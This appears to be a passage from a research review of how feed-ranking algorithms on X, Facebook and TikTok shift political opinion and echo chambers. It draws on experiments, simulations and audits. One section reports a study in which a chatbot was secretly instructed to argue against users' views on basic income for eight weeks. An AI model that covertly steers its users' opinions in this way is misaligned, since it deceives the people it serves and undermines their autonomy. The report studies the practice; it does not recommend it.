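The 0.12 s.d. shift in the index leads to almost the same threshold. Suppose that views on a question follow a bell curve, that people support a proposal if their view is above some cutoff, and that everyone moves towards support by the same amount. If a share $a_0$ supports the proposal at first, a shift of $d$ standard deviations changes support to

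$$a_1 = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(a_0) + d\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The table applies this formula, which is not from the paper, to the central estimate and to both ends of the confidence interval.

| Support before | After a shift of 0.04 s.d. | After 0.12 s.d. | After 0.21 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 24% | 26% |
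| 40% | 42% | 45% | 48% |
| 46% | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| 49% | 51% | 54% | 57% |

An opinion must start above about 45.2% to become the majority view under the central estimate, and above 41.7% under the most generous one. The 20% minority that takes over in Perra and Rocha's simulation would gain between one and six percentage points.

The assumption that everyone moves equally probably makes flipping a majority look too easy. If a feed mainly persuades people who already lean towards an opinion, it strengthens supporters' views but moves few opponents across the cutoff.

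The shift also applies only to people whose feeds change, and 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. If X had moved all such users onto the algorithm and each group had responded as it did in the experiment, opposition to the Trump investigations among X's active users would have risen by about $0.24 \times 5.5 = 1.3$ points. If one voter in five were an active user, the direct effect on the electorate would be less than 0.3 points. Such a shift could matter when opinion is split almost evenly, as it often is in elections, but it would not overturn most majorities.

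But the other 76% may have shifted similarly when they first used the algorithm, before the experiment began. If so, the algorithm's total effect on X's active users would be the full 5.5 points. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody measured those users' opinions before they started using the algorithm.

### A shift that stops or one that keeps going

All of these figures cover only seven weeks, but a platform can influence its users for years. The experiment surveyed users once before the change and once after, so it can't show whether the effect had levelled off by the end or was still growing.

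For example, hostility to the Trump investigations might have jumped to 25.2% within days and stayed there, as it would if people had strong anchors. Or the feed might have been converting about 1% of the remaining holdouts every week, as in the plain copying model, which would also give 25.2% at week seven.

| Time since the algorithm was switched on | If the shift stops | If the same rate of conversion continues |
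|---|---|---|
| Start | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| 2 weeks | 25% | 21% |
| 7 weeks | 25% | 25% |
| 6 months | 25% | 38% |
| 1 year | 25% | 53% |
| 2 years | 25% | 73% |

On the second path, the minority becomes a majority after about 46 weeks. With a sample of this size, a survey in week two would not have reliably distinguished the two paths. They differ by only about four points then, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups was nearly five.

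The shift may eventually stop. If the algorithm's influence kept growing, people who had used it all along should have been further to the right than people who had used it for only seven weeks, but the two groups ended up almost level. Among long-time users, 23.4% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of the recent switchers, and the figures for Zelensky were 41.0% and 40.9%. However, the groups had chosen different feeds to begin with, and nobody knows what the long-time users would have thought without the algorithm, so this is only a hint worth following up.

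Even if people simply copied what they saw, a longer experiment of the same kind might still understate the effect of pushing an opinion to everyone. Suppose a push reaches only one user, and her friends' support for the opinion stays at $a_0$. Under the copying rule, she holds that opinion with probability $a_0 + z(1-a_0)$ after every visit to her feed. With $a_0 = 0.196$ and the estimated $z$ of 0.036, her chance of holding it rises by 2.9 points the first time she reconsiders, then stays at that level. This rise is within the range of 0.8 to 10.2 points that Gauthier and colleagues measured. If the same push reached everyone, her friends' support would keep rising too, and the whole population would eventually adopt the opinion.

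If opinion across X were drifting to the right because people repeat what the algorithm shows them, both experimental groups would drift, and comparing them would not reveal the shift. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly argues that randomised trials in general are poorly suited to studying outcomes that emerge from a whole society, such as polarisation.

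Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, try to get round this problem with a simulation based on real data. They fitted a two-stage model to retweets by several thousand very active Italian Twitter users between 2018 and 2022. One stage estimates which politicians and news outlets each user sees in a given month, and the other estimates which of those the user retweets. In 54 of 55 months, the model matched users' behaviour better than simply assuming they would do the same as the month before. The researchers then replaced the simulated algorithm with a chronological feed and compared the results.

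In the simulation, the chronological feed spread users' attention more evenly and made the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlap more. An experiment that measures only individuals would not detect such an effect on the debate as a whole, which is a reason to be careful about concluding from the Meta study that a feed's ranking doesn't matter.

The model can't show whether the shift on X would have continued. It tracks retweets rather than opinions and simulates only one month ahead. A change in one user's behaviour doesn't affect anyone else in the simulation or carry over to later months. Users in the model never retweet a source they did not retweet the month before, so they can't discover new accounts, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence lasts. Running the simulation month after month wouldn't fix this, because its users could only lose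 sources, while the people who switched on X's algorithm gained them.

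## What researchers achieved by re-ranking feeds on purpose

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered, and could not control how far the algorithmic one leaned to either side. Other researchers have re-ranked feeds themselves, so they know what they changed and by how much. Most of them wanted to make supporters of rival parties dislike each other less, and they shifted those feelings by a degree or two on a 100-degree scale.

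### Changing a feed without the platform's help

For an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension, a small program that runs inside Chrome or Edge. (*Science* published the final version in November 2025.) Whenever a participant opened the algorithmic feed, the extension worked as follows:

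1. X sent a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepted the batch before the browser displayed it and passed it to the researchers' server.
2. A small language model picked out the posts about politics or social issues.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, such as whether it expressed dislike of the other party's supporters or support for political violence. A post with at least four yeses counted as hostile.
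4. The server changed the order of the posts and sent them back, and the browser displayed them as if they had come straight from X.

This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded, and the researchers gave the control groups the same delay.

To reduce hostility, the server moved each hostile post down by a number of places equal to its position times its score times ten. A post in fifth place with a score of four would drop 200 places, which is further than most participants scrolled in a day. To increase hostility, the server inserted hostile posts at random positions, about one for every 30 posts. It took them from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, because the researchers could not access all of X's posts.

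### A week with more or less hostility

The 1,256 people who completed the study used X normally for three days and then spent seven days with either a changed feed or, in the control groups, the original one. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) in surveys within the feed and in a final survey the day after the experiment.

| | Less hostility | More hostility |
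|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Feeling towards the other party, final survey (95% interval) | +2.1 degrees (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Feeling towards the other party, inside the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, inside the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The two effects are about the same size, but exposure to hostile posts changed much more in one group than in the other. Participants looked at an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of which would normally have been hostile. By a rough calculation, one group saw 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other only four more. Adding a post may have a larger effect than hiding one, particularly as the added posts came from the 100 most hostile available. But the intervals are so wide that the true effects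 could differ several-fold.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the shifts with three years or more of change in American partisan feeling. That comparison describes only the size of the shifts, and a second week would not necessarily have added another three years' worth. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who was not involved, told Science Media Centre Spain that two degrees might look small but is meaningful in polarisation research. Nobody knows how long the shifts lasted, since the last survey came only a day after the experiment. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then.

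The changed feeds also had no detectable effect on seven related attitudes, including support for undemocratic practices and for partisan violence, once the researchers corrected for testing so many outcomes. They had excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of the people they screened, which made a strong result more likely.

Participants had agreed to install an extension that might affect their feed, but they could hardly tell what it was doing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said it had not. About 4% mentioned seeing more political posts, but these participants were spread evenly across the groups. A statistical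 model did no better than chance at identifying from the answers whose feed had changed.

### Five rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X during the 2024 US presidential election. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between the parties, chose three winners and added two of their own. They gave each of the 9,386 participants either one of the five rankers or an unchanged feed. Several rankers favoured "bridging" posts, which were likely to appeal to both parties or to encourage understanding between them.

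| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 s.d. |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042 s.d. |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 s.d. |
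| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 s.d. |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 s.d. |
| All five combined | | −0.027 s.d. |

Only the second ranker, Add News and the combined result were statistically significant. All five estimates are in the same direction, but they share a control group, so together they are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

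The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one started at about 40 degrees and narrowed by 1.5. On its own, this change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of it may have come from people rating their own party lower rather than rating the other higher.

Most other outcomes did not change detectably, including well-being, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Participants trusted other people slightly more but reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X, so depolarising a feed does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

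With ten main outcomes, one or two can look significant by chance. The combined fall in affective polarisation would not remain significant after a strict correction for this, but it is more believable because it agrees with Piccardi and colleagues' result.

### Why a longer trial did not find a larger effect

The trial ran for six months and had over seven times as many participants as the experiment on X, but its effect was no larger. A larger sample only makes the estimate more precise, but one might have expected the extra time to increase the effect.

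| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a changed feed before the last survey | 7 days | About 3 to 4 months |
| Average use on a desktop computer | 44 minutes a day on X | 8.5 minutes a day on all three platforms |
| Minimum share of political posts | 5% | None |
| Posts targeted | Hostile partisan posts | Different for each ranker |
| Main effect in degrees (95% interval) | Feeling towards the other party: 2.1 warmer (0.2 to 4.1) | Gap between the parties: 1.5 narrower (−0.1 to 3.0) |

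The longer trial changed participants' daily feeds much less. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so many participants would have seen the platforms' usual ranking for much of the day. Three of the five rankers were also not specifically designed to hide hostile posts.

Total exposure was still higher, at roughly 13 to 17 hours per person compared with about five in the experiment on X. If the effect grew steadily with each hour of scrolling, it should have been larger in the longer trial. The two results fit better with a shift that depends on the strength of the nudge and soon levels off, as in models with an anchor. But the experiments differ in so many ways that this is only weak evidence for anchors, and the intervals overlap so much that the true effects might be equal.

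Stray and colleagues also think the effect had levelled off, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But their published estimate combines a survey in the week before the election with one in January, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew in between. Some of the rankers had been running on Facebook for less than two weeks when the first survey began.

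The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. It would cover phones too, and less polarised users would share less polarising posts with their friends. Politicians, journalists and other creators would also have a reason to write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it.

The first of these arguments is the most secure. For the second, pushing everyone at once in the Friedkin–Johnsen example multiplies the effect by about two to five, depending on how open people are to influence, which would turn 1.5 degrees into roughly 3 to 8. Against the third, creators might learn to phrase attacks in language that the ranker promotes. Despite these uncertainties, a small effect that a company can maintain indefinitely across millions of users could matter more than a larger one that wears off, leaving aside whether a platform would be entitled to do this.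 Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce partisan hostility, mostly single sessions, had an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but it is doubtful that the effects lasted.

### A chatbot that argued quietly for eight weeks

None of these rankers was designed to change anyone's position on an issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to change people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They used a chatbot instead of a feed.

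Researchers built an AI assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of basic income, but only when the subject could come up naturally and at most once per conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

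Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers also treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal. On that measure, covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, an estimate compatible with no shift, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to influence users' views on basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned. The rest usually saw it in a few conversations at most, and the relevant sentences came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

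Rarity doesn't explain everything, however. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert chatbot moved the people it did reach by only 0.068 standard deviations. They also used earlier conversations to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings. The third of users predicted to give the most later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

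Timing probably exaggerates the contrast between the open conversation and the covert arguments. The researchers measured the conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In a side experiment, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, which fell to 0.10 three weeks later. If arguments about basic income fade similarly, the effects of occasional mentions would be unlikely to build up, and weekly surveys showed no sign that they did.

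This is evidence against the idea that any hidden push, however slight, soon adds up to a large change of opinion. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of frequent repetition, because two or three brief mentions in eight weeks are hardly repetition. A feed could deliver more than that in one evening, and it doesn't have to wait for someone to raise a subject, because people expect it to show them posts they didn't ask for. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 32% of the posts participants saw before the intervention were about politics or social issues.

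A feed can also push an opinion using other people's words, whereas the chatbot had to argue in its own voice. Its users rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary version, and were less willing to keep using it. Users of the re-ranked X feeds reported nothing similar, but the researchers asked them only one open question and might have learned more by asking directly about bias. However, a chatbot can answer a user's objections at length in an open conversation, which a post can't do. The 21-point shift is therefore a poor guide to what a feed could achieve.

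### Recommendations that lean to one side

No published experiment appears to have deliberately slanted a live feed towards one side of an issue. The closest work used an imitation of YouTube. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes four experiments in which about 9,000 people chose what to watch from recommended videos about gun control or the minimum wage. The researchers gave some participants a balanced selection and slanted the others' recommendations towards the political side of the video they had just watched.

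The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on opinions. Andy Guess, who also worked on the Meta feed experiment, told Princeton SPIA that the team could "rule out modest-sized effects on opinion over the short term". They could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of especially susceptible people.

But the slant depended on the viewer, so this was not a test of a stance nudge. Someone who had just watched a video for or against gun control would get more videos on the same side. A platform that wanted stricter gun laws would show both kinds of viewer videos in favour, so the people it most needed to persuade would be watching arguments they disagreed with.

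Researchers could build the missing experiment fairly easily by keeping the browser extension and replacing its eight questions about hostility with one about which side a post favours. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can change the recommender itself instead of altering its output in a participant's browser. That might also make it easier to change the feeds of whole groups of friends together.

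## Whether feed ranking creates echo chambers

The YouTube experiments gave viewers more videos from whichever side they had just watched. People who blame algorithms for echo chambers usually mean this kind of ranking by taste. In most models, ranking by taste moves people's opinions apart, while a nudge towards one opinion moves them in the same direction. A nudge can also divide people if only one side responds to it.

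### How clicks and opinions reinforce each other

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled a single reader of a news site. Every article takes one of two positions, +1 or −1, and the reader's opinion $x$ lies somewhere between them. At each step:

1. The site shows her an article with position $p$.
2. She clicks on it with probability $(1+xp)/2$. A reader at 0.2 would click on 60% of the articles at +1 and 40% of those at −1.
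3. Her opinion changes whether or not she clicks, because the headline alone influences her:

$$x(t+1) = \alpha x(0) + \beta x(t) + \gamma p(t).$$

The three weights add up to 1. The site records her clicks and, 95% of the time, shows her the position with the higher click rate so far. It shows the other position 5% of the time, in case her taste has changed. If the site settles on +1, her opinion in the long run averages

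$$\frac{\alpha x(0) + 0.9\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}.$$

The table applies the model to the high-street dispute, with +1 standing for closure. Ana starts at 0.2 and her neighbour Ben at −0.2. The weights ($\alpha = \gamma = 0.15$) come from the paper's simulations, but the comparison with a push does not.

| What the site shows | Ana ends at | Ben ends at | Gap (0.4 at the start) | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
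| Both positions equally often | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 50% each |
| Mostly the position each reader clicks on | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.10 | 75% each |
| Only articles for closure | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Ana 80%, Ben 70% |

Ranking by taste nearly triples the gap between the neighbours' opinions. With the push, their opinions end up as close together as with a balanced feed, but half a point further towards closure. In the long run, the push also gets as many clicks as ranking by taste, because readers in this model come to like what the site shows them.

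The second row assumes the site settles on each reader's own side, which isn't guaranteed. If Ana happened to ignore the first few articles for closure and click on one against it, the site could settle on −1 and leave her at −0.35. The risk is smaller for readers with strong views or strong anchors.

More variety would reduce the effect, but the site would get fewer clicks. If it showed the less-clicked position 20% of the time, Ana would end at 0.40 instead of 0.55, and her click rate would fall from 75% to 62%.

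The model has no moderate articles, so any reader with an opinion milder than 0.9 becomes more extreme when the feed settles on articles from her side. The model also leaves out readers' friends, although Rossi and colleagues point to research on Facebook suggesting that people's social connections filter political content more than the algorithm does.

### Where a 700-fold rise in polarisation comes from

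*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) added ranking by taste to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people average their starting opinion with their friends' opinions. Once opinions settle, the platform adjusts how much each pair of connected users see of each other to minimise disagreement between them. Opinions settle again, and the process repeats. The platform must keep each user's total interaction the same and can change the network only up to a limit.

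They ran this on 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi election and 556 users of Reddit's politics forum. When the platform could change the links' weights by up to 50%, measured in a way that counts large changes more heavily, polarisation rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and 700-fold on the Reddit one.

These multiples are so large mainly because both groups started close to agreement. Chitra and Musco measure polarisation by the variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Reddit users' variance rose 700-fold, so it must have started at 1/700 or less, a standard deviation below 0.04. Because variance squares distances, a 700-fold rise in variance is only a 26-fold rise in standard deviation.

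The paper calls this starting point a "fragile consensus" and explains it with two equal camps, whose members start at +1 and −1. If each person has an average of $c$ links to the other camp, the camps settle at about

$$x = \pm\frac{1}{2c+1}.$$

| Links to the other camp per person | Where the camps settle | Polarisation, relative to ten links |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 1 |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 4 |
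| 2 | ±0.20 | 18 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 49 |
| 0 | ±1.00 | 441 |

Links within a camp don't affect whether the population splits into echo chambers. A few friendships between camps are enough to prevent a split, so removing them has a very large effect.

This depends on people being very weakly anchored to their starting opinions. A person's starting opinion counts as much as one friend's opinion, and the average Reddit user had 32 links, so if all links were equally strong, her starting opinion would get only 3% of the weight. With stronger anchors, people would have disagreed more to begin with, so disagreement would have had less room to rise dramatically.

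The platform's method matters just as much. Chitra and Musco also tried a version that discouraged the platform from concentrating its changes on a few links, and polarisation then rose by at most 4% on either network. In the original version, disagreement between connected Reddit users rose at the 50% limit, even though the platform was trying to reduce it. A real company might notice the increase and stop adjusting the feed this way.

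In this model, ranking can bring back disagreement that contact between friends had reduced, but it can't make a population more polarised than its members' starting opinions. It also leaves the average opinion unchanged, so it is a poor way to move a population towards one side.

### When one post reaches everyone

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, extended the loop to 500 users watching short videos. Users watch more of a video if it leans the same way they do. The recommender suggests videos based on what each user has liked and watched, and what is popular with everyone.

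The change in polarisation depended on people's initial opinions. When most people began near the middle and recommendations closely followed their past behaviour, the average distance from the mean opinion rose by about 34%. A population that began in two camps became slightly less polarised.

Polarisation also depended on how many positions the available videos covered. With only two extreme positions, as in the single-reader model, both populations polarised sharply. When a third, neutral position was added at a moderate level of personalisation, the neutral video went viral and opinions gathered around it instead. With eleven or more positions, most users could find videos close to their existing views, and opinions changed little.

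A viral video acts much like an unplanned stance nudge. In one run, a video at 0.1 went viral late in the simulation, the recommender showed it to everyone, and opinions gathered between 0.1 and 0.2. Mild videos have an advantage because opponents watch more of them. By the paper's formula, an opponent at −0.6 watches 43% of a video at 0.1 but only 5% of one at +1, so a single viewing of the mild video moves her about four times as far.

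Real platforms may benefit less from this. The model measures popularity across the whole population, so the two camps can't each have their own viral video. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) also lets creators adapt their content to the audience the recommender finds for them, and reports that ranking purely for engagement makes opinions cluster more.

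### Groups that separate before they disagree

In the models described so far, the platform alone decides who sees whom, but in *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), users also choose whom to follow. The 500 simulated users each follow about fifteen others and shift their opinions towards posts within 0.45 of their own view, on a scale from −1 to 1. Occasionally, a user unfollows someone she disagrees with and follows whoever wrote a recommended post she agrees with.

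Users' opinions and whom they follow then change together, and either can change first. In two runs with random recommendations, users changed whom they followed at the same rate, but posts moved opinions ten times as strongly in one run as in the other. In the run with stronger influence, opinions split into two camps while the camps still followed each other. In the run with weaker influence, users had sorted into separate groups before their opinions moved far apart.

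When people change their opinions about as fast as they change whom they follow, recommending posts that match a user's opinion is more likely to separate people into groups before their opinions polarise than recommending accounts with shared contacts is. An opinion survey could miss this separation, because people would be losing touch with the other side while their opinions showed little polarisation.

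Separation didn't always lead to polarisation, however. When users never reposted, groups that had separated almost always came to agree in the end, but with reposting, many of them became rival camps. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reposts amplify small differences of opinion that would otherwise disappear. They have not yet fitted the model to data from a real platform, and its network lacks the hugely popular accounts that real platforms have.

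### Breaking up clusters with random posts

If echo chambers form because people rarely meet those who disagree with them, a little random contact might break them up. Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2022) tested this in *Depolarization of opinions on social networks through random nudges*, using a model where people mostly interact with those who think alike, and each interaction strengthens the opinion they share. Without random contact, the population split into two camps. When active users had a 1% chance of interacting with people at random, the camps merged into a single group centred on the middle of the opinion range.

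Above 1%, most runs ended with everybody on the same side, and which side was random. Once people mix freely, a small majority that arises by chance reinforces itself until everyone has joined it. Breaking up echo chambers can therefore leave everyone with the same opinion instead of more moderate ones. Pal and colleagues suggest exposing only some users to random contacts.

*Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (Currin, Vallejo Vera and Khaledi-Nasab, 2022) used the same basic model but did not alter who interacted with whom. Each user received the average opinion of 30 randomly chosen people, and her own opinion moved up or down depending on whether that average was above or below the population's. The camps merged when each user had her own sample, but when everyone received the same sample, the population remained polarised or swung to one side. Very strong nudges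 also merged the camps, but left more people with extreme opinions. The camps soon formed again after the nudges stopped.

This is weaker evidence for showing people varied opinions than it might seem. A user's own opinion doesn't affect the direction of the nudge, so if her sample favours closure slightly more than the town does, she moves further towards closure even if she is already its strongest supporter. Random noise unrelated to anyone's opinion also merged the camps. Sample size made almost no difference, probably because the formula multiplies each nudge by the square root of the sample size. That cancels the steadying effect of averaging, so 30 opinions move a user about as much as one.

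### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

The most direct test with real people was another of the Meta studies from the 2020 US election, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). For three months, the experiment reduced the posts that some of its 23,377 consenting users saw from friends, pages and groups with politics similar to their own. These like-minded sources supplied about 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with about 54% for the comparison group.

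The researchers detected no change in any of the eight main attitudes they measured, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

The experiment cut posts from users' own side by a substantial one third, but it did not give them a balanced feed. The share of posts from sources on the other side rose only from about 21% to 28%, so sources without a clear leaning replaced most of the lost posts. In the fragile-consensus calculation, contact with the other side maintains the consensus, and this experiment increased that contact by only a third. American partisans in 2020 were also far from any consensus.

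The experiment shows that like-minded posts did little to sustain polarisation over three months. Users had chosen many of the friends and pages in their feeds, so the experiment does not show how those feeds became so one-sided. It also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, whose friends kept seeing their usual posts.

### Clusters without a recommender

Software that suggests accounts to follow could be one reason feeds are one-sided. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated networks of 400 users with and without such suggestions. The suggestions consistently strengthened echo chambers only where people already tended to share their community's opinion and the communities still had many links between them. In networks that had already separated, the suggestions made little difference or even mixed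 the groups slightly. The same may be true of Facebook, where users had formed friendships and followed accounts for years before the experiment.

Users' choices about whom to unfollow mattered far more. In these simulations, each new follow replaced an old one. Cinus and colleagues measured the correlation between users' opinions and those of the people they followed. In one well-connected network of mostly like-minded people, suggestions raised the correlation by 0.08 when users dropped contacts at random, and by 0.76 when they tended to drop people they disagreed with.

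Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a simple platform without personalised recommendations. Its users were language models with profiles based on American survey respondents. They could post, repost and follow each other, and partisan echo chambers still formed. The six remedies tested, including a chronological feed, helped only modestly and sometimes made things worse. A language model given a Republican profile may follow other Republicans more reliably than a real person would, so the simulation probably exaggerates how easily people sort themselves.

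Still, clusters also formed under random selection in Perra and Rocha's simulation and under random recommendations in the model by Zhao and colleagues, so echo chambers evidently don't require a recommender. But a recommender can make them form faster, because people can only follow accounts they have come across. Users who switched on X's algorithm went on to follow more conservative activists.

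### When a push unites people and when it divides them

A push makes opinion more uniform if both sides respond to it, as Ana and Ben do in the single-reader model, but it can produce two camps if only people who already lean towards the promoted opinion respond. Suppose half the town is at 0.3 and the other half at −0.3. If a push for closure moves the supporters to 0.4 and the opponents ignore it, the town's average rises by 0.05, but the gap between the camps grows from 0.6 to 0.7. Something similar may have happened in the X experiment, since Democrats barely moved.

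Existing clusters delay a platform's push for one opinion if people copy what they see, but can stop it if people need to see an opinion several times before adopting it. For example, residents might switch only when at least a quarter of the posts they see about the high street favour closure, roughly the threshold in the naming game. If 15% of the posts from a resident's friends favour closure, the platform can reach her threshold by replacing 12% of the posts she sees with ones that favour closure. If she lives in a cluster where nobody favours closure, it would have to replace 25%.

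A push of 15% would therefore win over the mixed neighbourhoods and leave the closed ones as they were. The town would then consist of two camps with little contact. The opponents' clusters would have existed before the push converted everybody around them, but someone who saw only the result could easily conclude that the platform had created the echo chambers.

Researchers would need to know the order of events to tell these explanations apart. They could randomly give new users an algorithmic or a chronological feed, then record each month whom each user follows and what they think. If ranking creates echo chambers, users with the algorithmic feed should follow more people on their own side. If the platform is promoting one opinion, both supporters and opponents of that opinion should see and follow more accounts that favour it.

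## Whether platforms push opinions, and whether outsiders could tell

To show that a platform is deliberately pushing an opinion, an investigator has to establish three things. First, the feed must favour one side more than it otherwise would have for the same users. Second, engagement must not account for the whole tilt, since provocative posts rise in a ranking even when nobody at the company favours their message. Third, there must be evidence of intent, such as an internal instruction or code that gives one side's posts a bonus.

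Audits have found a tilt to the right on both X and TikTok. Engagement could explain much of the tilt on X, while the cause on TikTok is unknown. None of these audits proves that anyone at either company tried to change users' opinions.

### Two audits of X

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts to compare Twitter's algorithmic and chronological feeds during the American midterm elections of November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the platform. Each account began by following one Democratic or Republican candidate for the Senate, then gradually followed more people. Twice a day, the researchers saved the first 50 posts in each of an account's two feeds, collecting 90,544 posts from 18 accounts.

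The researchers scored each post's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The algorithm moved the average score 0.12 to the right. Following mostly right-leaning instead of mostly left-leaning accounts moved it by 1.54, about 13 times as much. The automated accounts never liked, shared or replied to anything, so their engagement can't have caused the tilt, but the recommender could still have learned from other people's engagement.

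In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) studied real users instead. They reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from 806 Americans in February 2023, and classified accounts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral according to who followed them. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares the mix of accounts that users followed with the mix in their algorithmic feeds.

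| Users | Left-leaning accounts: followed | Left-leaning accounts: in the feed | Right-leaning accounts: followed | Right-leaning accounts: in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 39% | 7% | 14% |
| Independents | 30% | 24% | 22% | 29% |
| Republicans | 6% | 5% | 50% | 57% |

The share of right-leaning accounts rose by six or seven percentage points in every group. Ranking by users' own tastes alone would have given Democrats more left-leaning accounts, so the table looks more like a push towards one side. But ranking by engagement could produce the same pattern if right-leaning accounts provoked more reactions from every group.

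The tilt is also older than Musk's ownership. Efstratiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Twitter's own researchers, with about two million users, which found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. Musk could still have increased the tilt or chosen to keep it.

### What the favoured accounts had in common

To look for causes, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones. For each of 2,667 accounts, they compared how many of these users would see it in the algorithmic feed with how many would see it in the chronological one. They then checked which traits were associated with a larger audience in the algorithmic feed.

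Accounts gained exposure if more of their posts stirred up conflict, as judged by a language model. The average share of such posts was 30% for right-leaning accounts, 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Accounts also gained exposure if Musk had replied to them or reposted them since buying the company, which he had done for 17% of right-leaning accounts and 4% of left-leaning ones. Paying for Twitter Blue made no detectable difference.

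Right-leaning accounts no longer did better than neutral ones once the researchers allowed for these and other traits. They conclude that the algorithm probably favoured accounts for their behaviour and closeness to Musk, not for conservative politics in itself.

Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments, so the measured traits don't explain the whole gap between left and right. Adjusting for Musk's attention may also remove part of the bias an investigator is looking for. If the owner mostly replies to one side, and the system then shows those accounts to more people, his preferences tilt the feed even though no rule mentions politics. But the comparison can't establish that this happened, because Musk may have replied to accounts that were already becoming prominent.

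### The owner's own account

Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched users and in the algorithmic feeds of 179, nearly half. No other account gained as much, even though the algorithmic feeds contained only about half as many different accounts overall. The official account of the US president, which came second in both feeds, appeared in the chronological feeds of 74 users and the algorithmic feeds of 68.

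More participants followed Musk than any other account, which explains why he led even in the chronological feed, but not why his reach nearly doubled when the algorithm chose the posts. His posts may have attracted an unusual number of reactions, or the company may have given them special treatment. The analysis of account traits can't settle this, because the researchers capped the most extreme gains and losses before running it.

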